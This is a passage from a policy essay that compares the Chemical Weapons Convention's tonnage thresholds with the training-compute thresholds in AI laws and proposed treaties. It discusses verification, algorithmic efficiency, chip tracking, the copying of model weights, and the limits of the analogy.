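Lawmakers can also attach duties to the developer. California's law does this in part, reserving its heavier requirements for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would vary duties such as independent audits and incident reports by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

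A rule that applies to a company can cover everything the company does with AI, including models it uses only internally and the compute that runs them. The company cannot escape the rule by training its next model more efficiently. Revenue and spending are also easier to audit than FLOP, because companies already keep accounts.

Rules based on company size can miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a firm with little revenue avoids them even if its training run is enormous. A rule based on company size alone would also exempt a small firm that reproduces an older frontier model for a few million dollars. Such firms will become more common as training gets cheaper, so company rules work best for risks that appear first at the leading developers.

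## How far does the comparison between tonnes and training compute hold?

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts tonnes and recent AI laws count training compute because officials can check these quantities but cannot directly measure the ability that worries them. Many writers on AI treaties have borrowed from the Convention, but none appears to have compared its tonnage thresholds with thresholds for training compute. Any conclusions from the comparison are therefore inferences from the two sets of rules and the history of the technologies they cover.

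### What AI researchers have borrowed so far

Research on verifying AI agreements draws mainly on nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that this field has more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. Outside it, the only two major arms control agreements with such requirements since the Second World War are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the abandoned Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

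Researchers who do use the Convention have mostly studied the OPCW as an institution. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined it alongside four other arrangements and concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification and expert staff who could keep up with the field. They also noted that the OPCW depends for serious penalties on the UN Security Council, where Russia has used its veto to protect Syria. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares controlling precursors to controlling computing power, and proposes challenge inspections at sites suspected of exceeding a compute threshold.

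*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. Its analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as bilateral treaties, in which the two states usually inspect each other.

Some of this borrowing gives the convention too much credit. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, yet Wasil and colleagues list the OPCW's authority to conduct them among the powers that made past agreements effective. The threat of an inspection may have deterred cheating, but nobody can show that it did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw a more useful lesson. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically,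 because states hesitate to accuse a violator that has a powerful patron.

### One weakness in two sets of rules

Tonnage and compute thresholds share a weakness described in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article. Lawmakers regulate a proxy because the harm they want to prevent is hard to define or measure, and the proxy stops matching the law's purpose when the technology changes.

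One of the article's examples closely resembles the compute thresholds, although the article does not discuss the Convention. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which in 1991 it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million operations a second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit six times, to 85 billion, an average of about one doubling a year. By the late 1990s buyers could also link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on each machine no longer achieved much. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

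Linking cheap computers is similar to numbering up in chemistry, and today's thresholds work better against it. The 200-tonne threshold for unlisted chemicals applies to the combined output of all the plants on a site, and a training-compute threshold applies to the combined computation of all the chips used to train a model.

A proxy can also cover too much and too little at the same time. The 200-tonne threshold includes large makers of harmless chemicals and leaves out some makers of very potent drugs. Compute thresholds are developing the same problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Better algorithms will also let developers build models as capable as today's while staying below the threshold.

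### Tonnes measure output and FLOP measure input

Tonnage thresholds mostly count what comes out of a plant, while compute thresholds count the work that goes into a model.

The two thresholds lose force in different ways. Flow chemistry weakens the link between a plant's size and what it can do, but an attacker still needs the same amount of a nerve agent, because a kilogram is equally dangerous however it is made. Algorithmic progress reduces the quantity that the compute threshold measures, because a developer needs less compute for the same capability.

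A cap on output therefore achieves more than a cap on input. The Convention's one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals limits how much of the dangerous product a state may have, but a ceiling on training compute does not limit capability in the same way. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below the amounts in common use would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

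Counting inputs gives regulators more time than counting only the previous year's output, as the Convention does for unlisted chemicals. This is partly why Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute the best available first filter. But compute is a weaker indicator of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute an even more distant one.

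Tonnes and FLOP are therefore not each other's closest counterparts:

| Chemical production | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Tonnes of a finished chemical | Results of capability tests |
| Reactor volume × operating hours | Chip speed × training time, which gives FLOP |
| More potent products | More efficient algorithms |
| Small flow plants | Training spread across small, distant clusters |
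| Precursors | Chips and electricity |

The Scientific Advisory Board's concern about potent drugs resembles the problem of algorithmic efficiency more closely than its concern about microreactors does. A more potent drug has a greater effect per kilogram, much as a better algorithm yields more capability per FLOP. But the potency of a known chemical is fixed, so a chemist who wants more potency must find another substance. One good algorithm can improve many later models, and further improvements build on it.

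Small flow plants have more in common with distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run across distant groups of chips. Both make the equipment harder to recognise without lowering the tonnage or the FLOP count. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters with distributed training, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest runs.

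### Decades against months

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the Convention's inspection rules from 1997 largely still work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Chemical factories have changed more than the weapons have, but still slowly. More than 20 years after the first warnings about microreactors, the pharmaceutical industry still mainly uses batch production.

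A compute threshold can become outdated while governments are still negotiating it. A technical change to the Convention can take about 14 months even if nobody objects. If the compute needed for a capability halves every 8 months, a threshold that took as long to adopt would already be too high on its first day:

2^(14/8) ≈ 3.4 times too high

With a halving time of 3 months, it would be about 25 times too high.

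The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, has tried to design a treaty that could adapt faster. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes governing bodies that closely resemble the OPCW's. The Director-General could change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Governments that have left the tonnage thresholds unchanged for decades might not give an official so much power, but a compute treaty without a similar arrangement would soon be out of date.

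### Precursors, chips and power

Chemical production leaves traces in precursor purchases, and large-scale AI training leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity use. Chips are easier to follow in some ways, because three companies dominate the manufacture of the most advanced ones, while companies around the world trade precursors in bulk for ordinary products. A regulator could also give each chip an identifier and record its owner.

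But a precursor is used up, so the amount delivered limits how much product a plant can make from it, whereas a chip can keep working for years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares a chip to a centrifuge that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. It adds that chips are harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

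Because chips can be reused, it is hard to choose how small a cluster governments can safely ignore. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later version of MIRI's draft, would leave clusters unmonitored if they had no more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after two years the same capability would take an eighth as much compute, or about three months on the same cluster.

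Efficiency gains therefore weaken the physical evidence as well as the legal threshold. To counter this, MIRI proposes restricting research that would make AI development more efficient. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also predicts that control over chip manufacturing will weaken by about 2032 (pessimistic estimate) or 2036 (optimistic estimate), as other countries build their own factories and distributed training improves.

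### A chemical is used up, but a model can be copied

An attacker who uses a chemical weapon has less of it afterwards and must make more to attack again. Each new batch requires materials and work, which gives the authorities another chance to notice. States can also destroy a stockpile while inspectors watch.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are a digital file. Once a developer has published them, nobody can recall every copy. A compute threshold that misses the training run may never catch the model, because later users do not need to repeat the training. Inspectors could watch a company delete its own copy but could not be sure that no others existed.

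The weights of the largest models can take up terabytes, which may make theft easier to notice, and anyone who wants to run such a model still needs suitable chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that in nuclear history, access to weapon designs was often not enough to produce a bomb. This is only partly reassuring, since stolen weights are much closer to a finished product than a design is, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

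### The rule behind the number

The Convention can tolerate inaccurate thresholds because its general-purpose criterion applies at any quantity. An error in a threshold affects declarations and routine inspections, but not what is illegal.

AI laws have much weaker protection of this kind. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since it bans some uses of AI regardless of a model's size and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. The frontier laws in California and New York do not ban any dangerous capability regardless of scale, so a model below their threshold may escape their duties. Other laws still apply to how people use such a model. For example, someone who used a small model to help make a chemical weapon would break laws that implement the Convention.

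Some proposals would add a broader rule. Scher and colleagues would ban the development of superintelligence "by any means" and use FLOP thresholds to help enforce the ban. This resembles the Convention's general-purpose criterion because the ban would still apply if someone found a method that needed little compute. But the ban depends on what a system could do, while the criterion depends mainly on what someone intends to do with a chemical. Under their draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whereas exceeding a Convention threshold for ordinary industrial chemicals creates no presumption of guilt.

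*The LLM Mirage* (2026) recommends replacing rules about inputs with a standard based on both intent and capability. It draws on the law of armed conflict, which can assess a weapon by its effects instead of its physical mechanism. Tech Policy Press's *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* similarly argues that rules should depend on a system's proposed use. Both approaches would work better when applied to a model's users than to its developers, because one general-purpose model can serve millions of purposes that its developer never considered.

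### What each field could learn

The most useful lesson for AI is to back up the compute threshold with a rule that applies at any scale. The Convention also shows the value of setting different thresholds for different dangers. Its declaration thresholds range from 100 grams to 200 tonnes, a factor of two million. President Biden's revoked executive order did this in a small way by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold.

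In the other direction, the OPCW could benefit from a power like the Commission's to designate individual cases below the threshold. It could then add a highly relevant drug plant to the inspection list without lowering the threshold for everyone else. Member states would have to agree to this power, and somebody would have to tell the OPCW about a plant before it could designate it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends checking regularly whether a proxy still serves its purpose. The Convention's Review Conferences must consider scientific developments but have no specific duty to reconsider the tonnages.

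The OPCW has begun to look at AI policy for ideas. In its work plan, an OPCW working group asked which existing AI safeguards and governance frameworks could help prevent misuse related to the Convention (OPCW, 2025). That question is about AI tools rather than how to set thresholds.

Other lessons from compute thresholds do not apply to chemistry. Regulators could tie a compute threshold to a measured rate of algorithmic progress, but chemistry has no comparable rate that states could use to decide how far to lower a tonnage threshold. MIRI's proposed restrictions on efficiency research would not suit chemistry either, because flow reactors also make ordinary production safer.

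### The case against the analogy

The best reason to reject the comparison is that the Convention's thresholds help to verify a prohibition that nearly every state has accepted, whereas governments have not agreed which AI capabilities to forbid, or whether to forbid any. The destruction of the declared stockpiles is therefore no evidence that a compute threshold would work.

The technologies also differ in how they can be inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector can test a sample for a forbidden substance. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise see AI's general-purpose nature as an obstacle to controlling it.

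*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* offers a partial answer: many of the precursors, machines and factories behind chemical weapons have legitimate uses, even if the weapons themselves may not, and the OPCW inspects such factories every year. This shows that inspectors can work inside a civilian industry, but not how they would recognise a violation without an agreed definition of one.

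The objection rules out using the Convention's record to predict how an AI treaty would fare, but the tonnage thresholds can still be studied as an example of a proxy that remains in use after some of the conditions that made it useful have changed. The supercomputer export controls are a closer match to compute thresholds even here, since they also counted operations and computing progress also overtook them. The Convention is more useful for studying two things the export controls lacked, a prohibition that applies at any quantity and an international inspectorate to help enforce it.
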